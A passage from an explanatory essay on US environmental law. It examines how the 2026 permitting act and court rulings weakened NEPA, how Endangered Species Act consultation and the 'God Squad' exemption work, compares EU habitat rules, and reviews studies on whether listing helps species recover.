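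Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, which five justices supported, told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on which effects to study and how thoroughly. A judge should ask whether the agency's choices were reasonable, not whether a better study was possible. The builder can keep the approval even if the study is deficient, unless there is reason to think the agency would have refused the project after a proper study. Agencies hardly ever refuse, so few challengers will be able to show that. The other three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the regulator could not lawfully reject a railway because of what its customers did with the oil.

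The ruling was about NEPA, and other statutes still apply. The National Law Review describes a later Montana case in which a court found the government's plans too vague. The judge could insist on more because forest law and the Endangered Species Act required specific analysis.

### What the 2026 act changed

Congress went further than the court. Senators revised the permitting bill in November 2026, so commentary on the September draft is partly out of date. According to LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025), a running record of the bill, the House then accepted the Senate's version 249 to 176, and it became law.

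If the Methow Valley Citizens Council brought its case today, it would have 150 days to file instead of six years. Bookbinder thinks the shorter limit matters less than it seems, because groups that have followed a review usually sue quickly anyway. The council would go straight to the federal appeals court for its region, and it could sue only if it had commented on the draft study. The ENR and EPW Democrats, who summarised the November changes for the sponsors, say the comment requirement does not apply if the comment period came before the act.

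The September draft was stricter still about who could sue. Bookbinder reads it as limiting each plaintiff to issues that the plaintiff had personally raised. The draft also required an injury "amounting to direct harm" but did not define the phrase. The sponsors' list of later changes to the NEPA provisions does not mention dropping either rule. A judge who read "direct harm" narrowly could turn away some of the hikers whom courts have accepted as plaintiffs since *Morton*.

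If the council had won under the old rules, the court might have cancelled the permit. Joule Post reports that the act ends court-ordered shutdowns and that a court can now only send a flawed review back for correction. Even if the council won now, the ski company could clear the runs and pour the foundations while the Forest Service rewrote its chapter on deer.

The builder, however, gained a way to hurry the agency. Bookbinder writes that an applicant can enforce deadlines in court, and that the head of an agency that misses one may not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the work is done. The November text kept the travel ban and clarified that it covers the head of the Army Corps of Engineers. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law organisation that opposed the bill, found what appears to be a new one-year limit for permits that need neither an assessment nor a full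 statement.

Bookbinder (2026) points out in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that agencies may also ignore research published after they announce a study. A full statement can take years. If a biologist published a new count of the valley's deer during that time, the Forest Service would not have to read it.

### Does the duty still bind?

Bookbinder thinks the act has effectively repealed NEPA. An agency could publish a two-page statement finding that a coal plant in a poor neighbourhood would have no significant impact, and a judge could only order the agency to add to it. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, adds that the law will be hardest to enforce against officials acting in bad faith. Conscientious agencies will probably keep writing decent studies, but the power to cancel a permit was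 meant for agencies that would not.

The Institute for Progress, one of the bill's main supporters, had conceded part of this in *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, which compared ways to limit the remedy. The Institute noted that barring cancellation altogether would give builders the most certainty, but would reduce agencies' incentive to comply and leave courts unable to deal with extreme cases. It also considered keeping cancellation for exceptional cases, allowing it only where the error had probably changed the decision, and letting builders continue if they posted a bond, but Congress adopted none of these options.

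Supporters reasonably reply that the power to halt projects was no longer helping bystanders much. Bookbinder agrees, saying that judges have become far more reluctant to cancel permits over flawed paperwork because they know the agency will probably reach the same decision after redoing it. If so, the old remedy mostly delayed projects, including wind farms as well as oil railways. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) also defends the bill's exemptions for work such as putting new wires on existing power lines. Exempting that work is easy to justify, since the pylons are already standing and a long study would protect very little.

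C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that backed the bill, published a legal memo on the Senate's text by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The firm argues that NEPA will survive as part of the record an agency needs to defend its permits. A dam or pipeline usually also needs approval under other statutes, and with some exceptions the act leaves the remedies under those statutes largely unchanged. An agency that has not studied a river will struggle to show a court that it met its duties under water law.

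This is convincing where another statute protects the bystander, but not where only NEPA does. In the Methow valley, only NEPA covered the deer, which were never endangered, and at the time the owls, since the government did not list the northern spotted owl until 1990. For animals like these, the critics are probably right that a study will change a project only if the officials writing the study want it to.

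### Permits that are hard to take back

The act's "project certainty" provisions limit what officials can do after they approve a project. Section 1401 stops them from changing or revoking a federal permit in ways that would prevent the builder from finishing the project or running it at normal capacity. The Institute for Progress presents this as protection against political abuse, which had already occurred. In August 2025 the Trump administration ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about four-fifths complete.

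Earthjustice objects that the same rule protects permits that an earlier administration issued illegally. Officials can step in to prevent harm to health or the environment only if the harm is "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate". The Kihansi toad might have met that test, because biologists could see two hectares of its habitat drying out, but a salmon run that shrinks a little every year probably would not.

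Another important exception covers action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". Arnold & Porter read it as covering generally applicable laws, which would leave most environmental enforcement intact and let an agency act when the Endangered Species Act required it to. Earthjustice thinks the wording is so vague that nobody can predict how courts will interpret it. Both could be right, and until courts rule, a cautious official has reason to leave permits alone. Section 1402 lets developers sue over unfair treatment of their type of project, and Bookbinder warns that agencies could face billions of dollars in liability if they misjudge an exception. The November changes softened this section slightly. Courts will compare permit decisions with ten years of past practice instead of five, and the government can pay only under a court order or a court-approved settlement.

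The changes to species protection mostly affect who does the consulting and how fast. LegiList's summary of the Senate's text lists shorter timelines for some steps and does not mention any change to the ban on jeopardising a listed species. The act also lets states take over consultation from the federal wildlife agencies, which the Institute for Progress supports because federal consultation is slow. A state may well have more biologists on the ground and know its rivers better, but it may also want the project more. On the Elwha, a state official offered to waive the fish-passage law.

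## What happens when harm to a species is forbidden outright?

Under NEPA, the Forest Service could predict that a valley would lose its pair of spotted owls to a ski resort and permit the resort anyway. Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act, by contrast, bars federal agencies from jeopardising listed species and from destroying or badly damaging habitat that the government has designated as critical to them. An agency can't avoid these bans by showing that the project is worth more than the species.

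### From a first estimate to a veto

Suppose a county wants to build a bridge over a salmon river and needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps checks which listed species live there and estimates the harm itself. If it decides the bridge won't affect any of them, section 7 requires nothing further, and the government's biologists may never hear about the bridge. If it thinks the bridge may affect the salmon, it must consult the biologists at the National Marine Fisheries Service, which handles salmon and most marine animals. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles land and freshwater species.

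Most consultations stay informal. The biologists talk to the engineers and might suggest driving the piles in a month when no salmon are running. If the Corps then concludes that the bridge is unlikely to harm the fish, and the fisheries service agrees in writing, the work can go ahead.

Harm that the engineers can't design out leads to formal consultation. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *ESA Section 7 Consultation*, this may last up to 90 days, and the biologists then have 45 more to write a "biological opinion", though the agencies can agree to take longer. In the opinion, the biologists must judge whether the bridge would appreciably reduce the salmon's chances of surviving and recovering in the wild. Usually it wouldn't, even if it killed some fish. The biologists then set a limit on how many fish the project is permitted to kill or harm, and add minor measures to keep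 the number down. Without that permission, the deaths could break the act's separate ban on take.

If the biologists find jeopardy, they look for "reasonable and prudent alternatives". These are changes, such as releasing more water from a dam in spring, that would remove the jeopardy, still serve the project's purpose and be feasible for the builder. The agency in charge of the project could reject the finding, but it would then have to persuade a court that its own biology was better, and agencies hardly ever try. When no alternative exists, the project can't lawfully proceed unless a special committee exempts it.

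Once consultation has begun, neither the agency nor the builder may commit resources in a way that rules out an alternative.

The 2026 permitting act shortens parts of the timetable. In March 2026, a federal court struck down four provisions of the section 7 regulations and restored the pre-2019 versions, as the law firm Bracewell (2026) reported.

### The dam and the snail darter

The Supreme Court had to decide how absolute the ban was in a case about a small fish and a nearly finished dam. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that builds dams and sells electricity, began work on Tellico Dam in 1967. The dam had no generators, but a canal would carry water to the turbines of a neighbouring dam. TVA justified the project largely by the boating and fishing it would provide, and by the factories and new town it hoped would grow along the shore. More than 300 families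 had to leave their land, and the reservoir would cover the sites of several Cherokee towns, including the old capital, Chota.

Farmers and anglers used NEPA to halt work on the dam from January 1972 until late 1973, by which time TVA had produced an adequate impact statement. In August 1973, during the halt, David Etnier, a University of Tennessee biologist, was snorkelling in the Little Tennessee River when he found a three-inch fish he didn't recognise. It ate snails and lived over clean gravel in fast water, which the dam would replace with still water and silt. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act four months later. Hiram Hill, a law student, wrote a term paper on whether the act could stop the dam. He and his professor, Zygmunt Plater, petitioned the government to list the fish, called the snail darter, under the act. The government listed it in 1975, and they sued.

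By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, TVA had almost finished the dam and Congress had spent more than $100 million on the project. The trial judge had accepted that the reservoir would probably wipe out the darter, but thought it was too late to stop the project. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost", so judges could not weigh the fish against the dam. Justice Lewis Powell dissented because he could not believe that Congress had intended anything so wasteful.

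Congress responded within months. It kept the ban but created the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", a panel of mostly cabinet-level officials who can let a project go ahead even if a species dies out. An exemption needs at least five votes. The members must normally find that no reasonable alternative exists, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would spare the species, and that the project matters to the region or the nation.

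In January 1979 the committee considered Tellico and unanimously refused to exempt it. Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economist, pointed out that the dam was 95% complete and that its benefits still would not cover the cost of finishing it. The darter's legal protection had forced officials to compare costs and benefits, which they should have done before construction began. A law that forbids weighing an animal against a project can still lead officials to discover that the project is not worthwhile for people either.

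The dam's supporters then bypassed the committee. In June 1979 John Duncan, a congressman from Tennessee, added an amendment to a spending bill in under a minute, before most members knew what it contained. The amendment ordered TVA to complete Tellico regardless of the Endangered Species Act or any other law. The Senate narrowly accepted it in September, Carter signed the bill, and TVA closed the dam's gates in November.

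The darter survived anyway. Biologists had moved some fish to another river, and in 1980 Etnier found a population that nobody had known about. The government took the species off the list in 2022. In January 2025 Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues argued in *Comparative Species Delimitation of a Biological Conservation Icon* that it had always been the same species as the stargazing darter, which lives in Arkansas and Missouri. They had compared the genes and anatomy of the two fish. Plater objected that they had simply chosen too broad a definition of a species.

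If Near's team is right, the court stopped a dam to protect a population rather than a separate species. That might have made little legal difference, because the 1973 act also let the government list distinct populations of animals. Still, the case shows how much can depend on whether biologists name a group of animals as a species.

The ban delayed the harm to the river but did not prevent it. The farmers and the Cherokee had used the fish's legal protection partly to defend places that the act did not cover, and they lost those places.

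### Two findings in 88,290 consultations

*TVA v. Hill* gave section 7 a reputation for stopping projects. Malcom and Li (2015) checked that reputation against the Fish and Wildlife Service's records from 2008 to 2015 in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*. Of 88,290 consultations, 81,461 were informal and 6,829 formal. The service found jeopardy in two. Consultation did not stop or extensively alter any project, according to HeraldNet's *This study just undermined a huge myth about the Endangered Species Act*. The law firm Nossaman reports that the median informal consultation in the study took 13 days and the median formal one took 62, less than half the 135 days allowed.

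The word "extensively" is open to interpretation. In December 2008 the service found that California's two largest water projects would jeopardise the delta smelt, a finger-length fish. Its alternative restricted pumping for much of the winter and spring. The projects kept delivering water, but farmers who received less of it would probably not consider the change minor.

An earlier count, from the late 1980s and early 1990s, recorded 350 jeopardy findings in 73,560 consultations, or about one in 210, compared with about one in 44,000 in the later period. Either builders had become much better at avoiding harm to species, or the service had become less willing to issue jeopardy findings.

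The first explanation is plausible because the biologists can back their requests with the threat of a veto. An engineer who ignores a request for a wider culvert risks a formal consultation and perhaps a jeopardy finding. Danish developers redesigned projects early to avoid an impact assessment, and American builders have a stronger reason to do so when a listed species is involved. More than nine in ten consultations never became formal, which fits this explanation but would also fit if most of the projects were docks and culverts that posed little threat to begin with.

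Li, who worked with Malcom at the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, suspected that the service was partly to blame. He asked in Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act are not* (2015) why it had "virtually ceased finding" that projects threatened a species' survival. The law professor Oliver Houck had already argued in *The Endangered Species Act and Its Implementation by the U.S. Departments of Interior and Commerce* (1993) that the wildlife agencies were avoiding these jeopardy findings. A jeopardy finding can bring a call from a senator, which adding a few conditions to a project usually won't.

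Early redesign can't easily explain a two-hundredfold fall, because builders in the late 1980s had already heard of Tellico. The fisheries service, applying the same law, also found jeopardy in 1.5% of its formal consultations between 2000 and 2017, roughly fifty times the Fish and Wildlife Service's rate. Part of that gap probably arises because the government lists many salmon runs separately, and one project can endanger a single run more easily than a whole species. The fisheries service also has fewer consultations to complete.

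Sea turtles allow a fairer comparison, because the Fish and Wildlife Service protects them on the beach and the fisheries service in the water. In *Same law, diverging practice*, Evansen, Li and Malcom (2020) scored more than 120 turtle consultations against the agencies' own handbook. The fisheries service's consultations were generally more complete, but both agencies commonly failed to account for harm they had authorised in earlier consultations.

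That failure matters because the jeopardy test applies to one project at a time. A sea wall that removes one ten-thousandth of a turtle species' nesting beach won't threaten the species by itself, but ten thousand such walls would leave no beach. Dave Owen, another law professor, examined more than 4,000 biological opinions for *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms* (2012) and found that the agencies seldom used section 7 to prevent small losses of habitat.

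Both explanations are probably true of different projects. Biologists get builders to widen culverts and time construction better, though nobody has a good count of how often. They seem much less willing to confront a large project with political backing. That reluctance may also weaken their bargaining over culverts, since a builder who learns that they almost never veto a project has less reason to agree to changes.

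### When agencies judge their own projects

Consultation takes biologists' time, so officials have repeatedly proposed letting agencies judge the harm themselves. The George W. Bush administration adopted rules in 2008 that would have allowed this for many projects, but the Obama administration withdrew them in 2009.

Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel Data Show Expert Wildlife Agencies Are Important to Endangered Species Protection*, measured what agencies would miss if they assessed their own projects. Using the fisheries service's database, they compared what each project's own agency expected with what the service's biologists concluded in 24,893 consultations from 2000 to 2017.

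The agencies agreed with the biologists 79% of the time. When they disagreed, the agencies had underestimated the harm in 71% of cases. If the errors came only from ignorance, one might expect about as many overestimates as underestimates. The agencies probably lacked expertise, but they also wanted to finish their projects.

The most serious errors were rare. In 22 consultations, covering 14 species, the agency thought its project would do no significant harm, but the fisheries service found jeopardy. The service found jeopardy in only 72 consultations, so without its review, three in ten of the most serious cases might have gone ahead without a thorough study. All 72 projects could still go ahead with changes.

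The Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management agreed with the biologists about harm more often than most agencies did. The Environmental Protection Agency, which decides which pesticides farmers may use, tended to underestimate the harm, and pesticide decisions accounted for an unusually large share of the jeopardy findings for salmon. On river and harbour work, agencies often overestimated the harm and requested 159 formal consultations that weren't needed. Clearer rules on what counts as harm would have saved that effort without putting the fish at greater risk.

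The researchers assumed that the fisheries service was right whenever it disagreed with an agency, because nobody had recorded what later happened to the animals. Their data also omit projects that agencies never referred because they expected no effect. If agencies tend to underestimate harm when they know a biologist will check, they may well underestimate it more when they know nobody will.

The results support having a separate agency check the estimate, at least briefly, including when a state takes over consultation under the 2026 act. They don't mean that every project needs a long formal study.

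### The exemption committee and the Gulf of Mexico

The exemption committee has met very rarely. In 1979 it refused to exempt Tellico but exempted Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, whose builders had agreed to put $7.5 million into a trust for whooping cranes downstream. In 1992 the Bureau of Land Management asked it to exempt 44 timber sales in Oregon forests where spotted owls lived, and it exempted 13. Conservation groups sued, alleging that the White House had privately lobbied the committee's members, and the Clinton administration dropped the request the following year.

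All of those cases concerned particular projects, and the members had to weigh evidence about alternatives and benefits. But the act requires the committee to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. The committee first used this provision on 31 March 2026, when it exempted oil and gas activities across the Gulf of Mexico. The vote was unanimous and the meeting lasted about 15 minutes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil, gas industry secures Endangered Species Act exemption in Gulf of Mexico*.

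The animal most at risk is probably Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. About 50 remain, according to the Canadian news outlet CKOM, and ships serving the rigs can strike them. In 2025 the fisheries service found that the industry would jeopardise the whale, and it offered an alternative meant to prevent collisions.

Section 7 was not stopping oil production. Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* points out that no company had lost a permit or a development plan because of the act. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accepted that operations were not facing a halt at the time. According to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, he argued that environmental groups might persuade a court to cancel the biological opinions the industry relied on, and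 that drilling might then have to stop. He considered the supply of oil a matter of national security.

That risk was real, because in 2024 a federal judge in Maryland, Deborah Boardman, had cancelled an earlier opinion on Gulf drilling, though she delayed the cancellation so that the fisheries service could write a new one. But almost any large project with determined opponents faces a similar risk. If that justifies an exemption, the defence secretary could exempt many activities that have no direct connection with the armed forces. The conservation group NRDC, which sued over the decision, writes that President Trump has told the committee to meet every quarter.

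The exemption also ended disputes about whether the government had studied the whale properly. In January 2026 a judge in Louisiana ruled for the state and the oil industry, finding that the fisheries service "reached for confirmation of jeopardy" (Bloomberg Law, *Fisheries Service’s Data Deemed Flawed on Oil Impact to Species*, 2026). He ordered a new study. In April he withdrew the order because of the exemption (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action*, 2026).

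Environmental groups had meanwhile sued over the 2025 opinion because they thought it was not protective enough, although one judge had thought it too protective. Farah (2026), in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, reported that Boardman dismissed the groups' case in June as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. Neither court went on to get the opinion corrected.

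The June ruling did not decide whether the exemption itself was lawful. Opponents had filed five suits by mid-April, according to *Another green group steps into ‘God Squad’ fight* (Stevenson, 2026). They argue, among other things, that the committee skipped required procedures and could not exempt a whole industry at once. The Justice Department replied that some of them had sued in the wrong court because only appeals courts may review the committee's decisions (Bloomberg Law, *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues*, 2026).

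The exemption order keeps the existing measures to protect wildlife, including those meant to prevent ships from hitting whales. The Harvard program doubts that anyone can enforce them under the act now that section 7 no longer applies. The whale may therefore depend on the goodwill of the companies and of the officials who asked for the exemption.

### Europe asks for certainty

American biologists have to show that harm is likely. In 2023 a federal appeals court held in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* that the service had wrongly given right whales the benefit of the doubt when it estimated how many would die in lobster-fishing gear. The service had to use its best estimate and could not lean towards the worst case.

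Under Europe's Habitats Directive, doubt about whether a project will harm a protected site counts against the builder. The leading case, *Waddenzee*, concerned the Wadden Sea, a protected stretch of Dutch tidal flats where the government issued yearly licences to dredge for cockles. Conservation groups objected that the dredgers damaged the seabed and took food from eiders and oystercatchers. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled that the authorities could license the dredging only if "no reasonable scientific doubt" remained that it would not harm the site's integrity.

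The court also treated each yearly licence as a new decision, so decades of dredging there did not exempt fishermen from an assessment. The Dutch government ended mechanical cockle dredging from 2005 and compensated the companies. The ruling was not solely responsible, because ministers had already decided to do this as part of a deal that allowed gas drilling under the same sea.

The European test also applies to individual sites. A European authority has to assess what will happen to the particular marsh or heath, whereas an American project may ruin a good deal of habitat without official designation as long as the species is likely to survive elsewhere. The directive is therefore much better at catching the small, repeated losses that Owen found section 7 misses.

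A strict ban on harm can also make the directive very expensive to obey. For several years the Netherlands permitted farms, roads and houses near protected heaths on the expectation that nitrogen pollution, which kills the heather, would fall later. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court rejected that scheme because the future reductions were not certain, and about 18,000 projects stalled. Many of them would have added only a trace of nitrogen. The nitrogen was seriously harming the heaths, but the strict rule on new permits fell hardest on people who wanted to build, while existing farms produced much of the pollution.

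A government can still approve a project that fails the certainty test by using the directive's public-interest exception, which sets conditions on alternatives and compensating habitat. If the site holds the most threatened habitats or species, the government can cite only a few reasons, such as public safety, unless it first asks the European Commission for its opinion.

In 2000 the European Commission accepted Germany's plan to fill part of the Mühlenberger Loch, a tidal bay near Hamburg, so that Airbus could extend its factory and create jobs. Ludwig Krämer, a former Commission official, studied such cases in *The European Commission's Opinions under Article 6(4) of the Habitats Directive* (2009) and criticised the Commission for almost always agreeing with the government that asked for its opinion.

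In 2023 the European Union widened the exception for renewable energy projects by telling national authorities to presume that they serve an overriding public interest. A wind farm's developer still has to address alternatives and compensation, which is more than the American committee required of the oil companies in the Gulf.

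## Are the protected species better off?

The Fish and Wildlife Service almost never finds that a project would jeopardise a species, but the Endangered Species Act could still be keeping animals alive. The act also bans killing listed animals, and listing a species can bring money and biologists to help it. The act's supporters usually point to how few listed species have died out, while its critics point to how few have recovered, and both are right about the numbers.

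### Counting extinctions that did not happen

*Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, 2019) checked the fate of 1,747 American species, subspecies and populations listed under the Act. Only four had died out after listing, and another 22 possibly had.

To estimate how many species would have died out without the act, they multiplied the number of species on the list by the chance that such a species would die out within a century and by the fraction of a century that the average species had spent on the list. For the chance, they used 67%, an older estimate for species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature classes as endangered. The average time on the list was 25 years. Their published total implies about 1,740 species, and 1,740 × 0.67 × 0.25 gives roughly 291 extinctions prevented.

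The total is proportional to the assumed risk. If the risk were half as high, the act would have prevented about 146 extinctions, and at 20% about 87. Greenwald's team considers 67% cautious, because most species are very rare by the time they are listed. The total also depends on how the team spreads the risk over time. If a species has a 67% chance of dying out within a century and the risk is the same every year, its chance of dying out within 25 years is 24%, not 17%. That would raise the total to about 420. But if most of these species would have declined slowly and disappeared near the end of the century, 291 is too high.

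A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't measure what the act did. It would give the same 291 if the government had listed the species and then ignored them. It also counts any species that survived because of a state park or a pesticide ban as saved by the act. All four researchers work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which sues to get species listed, but they didn't invent the method, and it would have the same weakness whoever used it.

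The act probably saved some species. Biologists thought the yellowfin madtom, a small catfish, was extinct when they first described it in 1969. They later found survivors in two streams, and the species was listed in 1977. Officials and a conservation group then searched for more and returned the fish to rivers where it had died out. It now lives in three river systems. Nobody knows how many of the 291 species have a similar history.

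### Why so few recover

*Tracking species recovery status to improve U.S. endangered species act decisions* (Davis, Molano-Flores and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,669 species on the list and just over 70 that had left it because they recovered. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has compared the list to the Hotel California because 97% of species never leave (Inside Climate News, *The Trump Administration Dismisses the Endangered Species List as ‘Hotel California.’*). *The Endangered Species Act at 50* (2023), a partisan critique from the Western Caucus Foundation, argues that more than half of 62 official recoveries were really species that the government had listed because of faulty data. Such cases can be hard to classify. The snail darter, for example, survived partly in a population that nobody knew about when the government listed it.

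Recovery also takes a long time. Greenwald and colleagues cite an analysis of listed birds that had been protected for an average of 36 years, while their recovery plans called for 63. And species tend to have very low numbers when protection begins.

Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson (2022), in *Too few, too late*, compared the population sizes of species listed between 1992 and 2020 with those of species listed from 1985 to 1991, when the median vertebrate had 1,075 individuals left and the median plant fewer than 120. They found no significant change, although they used the highest figure whenever the government gave a range. They suspect that most of these species had become rare long before they were listed, and that the government was slowly clearing a backlog.

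The act gives the government two years to decide on a petition. The median wait was 5.9 years for species petitioned for in the 1990s, 9.1 years in the 2000s and 3.0 years after that. The last figure is probably too low, because species still waiting in 2020 would not have been in the data. Greenwald and colleagues count 47 species that died out while the government was considering them for listing. Among species lost after listing, 13 of the 19 with a population estimate had started with fewer than 100 individuals.

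Funding per species also fell by nearly half after inflation between 1985 and 2020, while the number of listed species more than quadrupled. Wilcove told Inside Climate News that the list is like "the critical care unit of the hospital", but built without paying for doctors or equipment.

New listings have almost stopped. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026), the current administration has listed three species in nearly two years, all under court orders, against an average of 34 a year since 1973. The center is suing over the delays, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the gap is very large. Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues identified 2,204 unlisted species that face documented threats and may need protection in *How many species in the United States warrant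 consideration* (2026). Stopping new listings also has the perverse effect of raising the share of listed species that have recovered, because newly listed species have not had time to recover.

Some species may never get off the list. Davis and colleagues asked 75 biologists to score 50 listed species, and about 38% of the species were declining with no known way to reverse it. One was *Phyllostegia kaalaensis*, a Hawaiian flowering plant that is extinct in the wild. Every one that conservationists planted in the wild died. For a species in that condition, staying on the list permanently may be the best realistic outcome.

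### Comparing like with like

Species are listed because they are already at risk, so a higher extinction rate among them doesn't show that listing harms them, just as the higher death rate in critical care doesn't show that hospitals kill patients. The number of extinctions among unlisted species is also weak evidence that listing helps. Of 108 American species known to have died out in the Endangered Species Act's first 21 years, 85 were unlisted, but far more species are unlisted to begin with.

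Some researchers have avoided this problem by comparing listed species with each other. Schwartz (2008), in *The Performance of the Endangered Species Act*, considered the improvement of listed species over time arguably the act's most notable success. But the species listed first differed from those listed later. Some of the early ones were close to extinction and hard to save, while others, such as birds of prey, were popular and faced a threat that was fairly easy to remove.

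A fair comparison requires a group of unlisted species that were in equally bad shape. Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina used matching to build one in *The Effectiveness of Listing under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2006; published in a journal in 2007). They took 135 listed and 295 unlisted vertebrates, all endangered to some degree in 1993. More than half of the listed species were in the worst category, compared with 12% of the unlisted species, so simply comparing averages would have been biased against the act.

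For each listed species, the researchers picked the four unlisted species that resembled it most. They matched on the type of animal, its size, how endangered it was in 1993 and how many scientific papers biologists had written about it. They also matched on the voting records of politicians in the states where it lived, because politics had influenced which species got listed. They then compared how each listed species' status had changed by 2004 with the average for its four matches, on a scale from 0 (extinct) to 5 (secure).

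On average, listing made no detectable difference, but the effect differed with funding. The best-funded quarter of listed species, which received 95% of the money, gained between 0.4 and 0.5 points relative to their matches, while the other three-quarters lost about 0.2 points. In other words, listing made a well-funded species about ten percentage points less likely to become more endangered, and a poorly funded one about 11 percentage points more likely.

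Protection could hurt a species if landowners destroy habitat before the rules can apply to it. The study offers this as its main explanation and suggests that funding may deter such destruction by bringing officials who watch the land, but it didn't observe any of this behaviour.

Matching can only account for measured differences, so the researchers calculated how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to overturn their results. The benefit of listing with money remained even if a hidden factor changed a species' odds of selection fivefold, but the harm from listing without money disappeared at twofold. When they used data on recent population trends instead of status scores, the harm remained and the benefit was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither result held in every test, though the trend test is weaker because data were missing for nearly half of the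 unlisted species.

No unlisted species in the sample had received a lot of money, so the study can't show whether money would have worked just as well without the law. It also covered only vertebrates, although most listed species are plants. The paper proposed testing the effect of money by pairing listed species with similar prospects and funding one of each pair at random. That would not test the effect of listing itself, and the paper considered it unlikely that any government would ever list species at random.

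### Recovery plans and critical habitat

A listed species is supposed to get a recovery plan, which sets out what it needs, and a designated critical habitat. Many species have waited years for one or both, so researchers can ask whether the species that got them did better than those still waiting.

Gibbs and Currie (2012), in *Protecting Endangered Species*, used the government's reports to Congress on 1,179 species from 1988 to 2006. Species that had been covered by a recovery plan for longer had met more of their recovery goals, but plans had no clear link to population trends. Designating critical habitat made no detectable difference to either measure. For the 218 species that could be compared before and after designation, the typical change was zero. In earlier studies, one team found that designation helped and two found no sign that it did.

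The result is less surprising given that critical habitat restricts only federal projects, and that agencies already have to avoid jeopardising the species wherever it lives. The Interior Department once argued that designation added nothing to the act's other protections.

Plans, funding, time on the list and the other factors together explained less than 13% of the differences between species. The outcome data are very poor, though, so this doesn't prove that the tools barely work. The reports often rested on one expert's judgment, and for the average species, the trend was unknown in about a third of them. Data this noisy could hide a sizeable effect, as Gibbs and Currie suspected. The link between funding and outcomes was clearer when they measured funding as a share of the amount requested in the recovery plan, since a sum that would greatly help a rare cactus might pay for very little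 work on a condor.

Since then the data problem has hardly improved. Nine of Davis's biologists scored past and future changes in the condition of the Winkler cactus, listed since 1998, and 58% of their scores were "unknown". About 80% of federal and state money goes to 5% of listed species, so a typical listed plant gets little help or monitoring.

### What deserves the credit

The most famous recoveries are the hardest to attribute. The pesticide DDT had thinned the eggshells of bald eagles, peregrine falcons and brown pelicans, and the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of it in 1972, a year before the Endangered Species Act. Charles Mann and Mark Plummer, two critics of the act whom Ferraro and colleagues cite, thought that only two of the recoveries up to the mid-1990s were due to the act: those of the American alligator and the Aleutian Canada goose. That seems too strict.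 Inside Climate News credits the eagle's return to several measures, including captive breeding, enforcement and habitat protection. Still, the eagles could hardly have come back while their eggs kept breaking. The DDT ban was also a prohibition, but it removed one cause of harm across the country, whereas section 7 deals with harm one project at a time.

The case for crediting the act's own bans is strongest where people were killing the animals directly. *Recovery of a US Endangered Fish* describes how the shortnose sturgeon came back in the Hudson River under a policy of "protect-and-wait", with no elaborate programme to boost its numbers. *Marine mammals and sea turtles listed under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019) reports recoveries in two more groups that people used to hunt. But the act shares the credit, since a separate 1972 law protects marine mammals and other countries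 have also cut back whaling.

A ban does much less against introduced animals, such as rats and mosquitoes, and the diseases they carry. Of the 97 listed species that Greenwald and colleagues classed as extinct or possibly extinct, 64 came from Hawaii and other Pacific islands, where these animals and diseases have devastated the native wildlife. A Center for Biological Diversity study of listed birds, reported by E&E News (2016), found that 85% of mainland populations had grown or stabilised under protection, compared with 61% on Pacific islands. The study had no unlisted birds for comparison, but the regional difference is what one would expect if the act works better against builders and hunters than against diseases such as malaria.

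*Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026), the newest evidence on hands-on work, traced 141 bird and mammal species worldwide that had fallen below 50 wild individuals at some point since 1950. Conservationists had intervened directly for 51 of them, for example by removing predators, putting up nest boxes or breeding animals in captivity. Of those 51, 61% recovered to at least 100 individuals, compared with only 2% of the other 90. Laws, protected areas and public campaigns had no clear link with recovery once the researchers allowed for direct work, but the estimate was so imprecise that a moderate benefit is quite possible. There were also hints that these measures reduced extinctions.

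Conservationists may have chosen the easier cases, so more money might not produce the same success rate elsewhere. But where the timing is known, most interventions began before the species fell below 50 individuals or fairly soon afterwards, so it is unlikely that the species were already recovering. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* (2025) also links moving and reintroducing animals with improvement on all three of its measures.

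The studies support spending more strongly than listing alone. The prohibition is still useful, because spending and prohibition often depend on each other. Captive breeding achieves little if a builder can clear the forest where the birds are to be released, and in the United States much of the money arrives because a species is on the list. The prohibition can also keep a population going until somebody pays for the rest of the work, though nobody has managed to measure how many species it has kept going this way.

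## Can damage in one place be made good in another?

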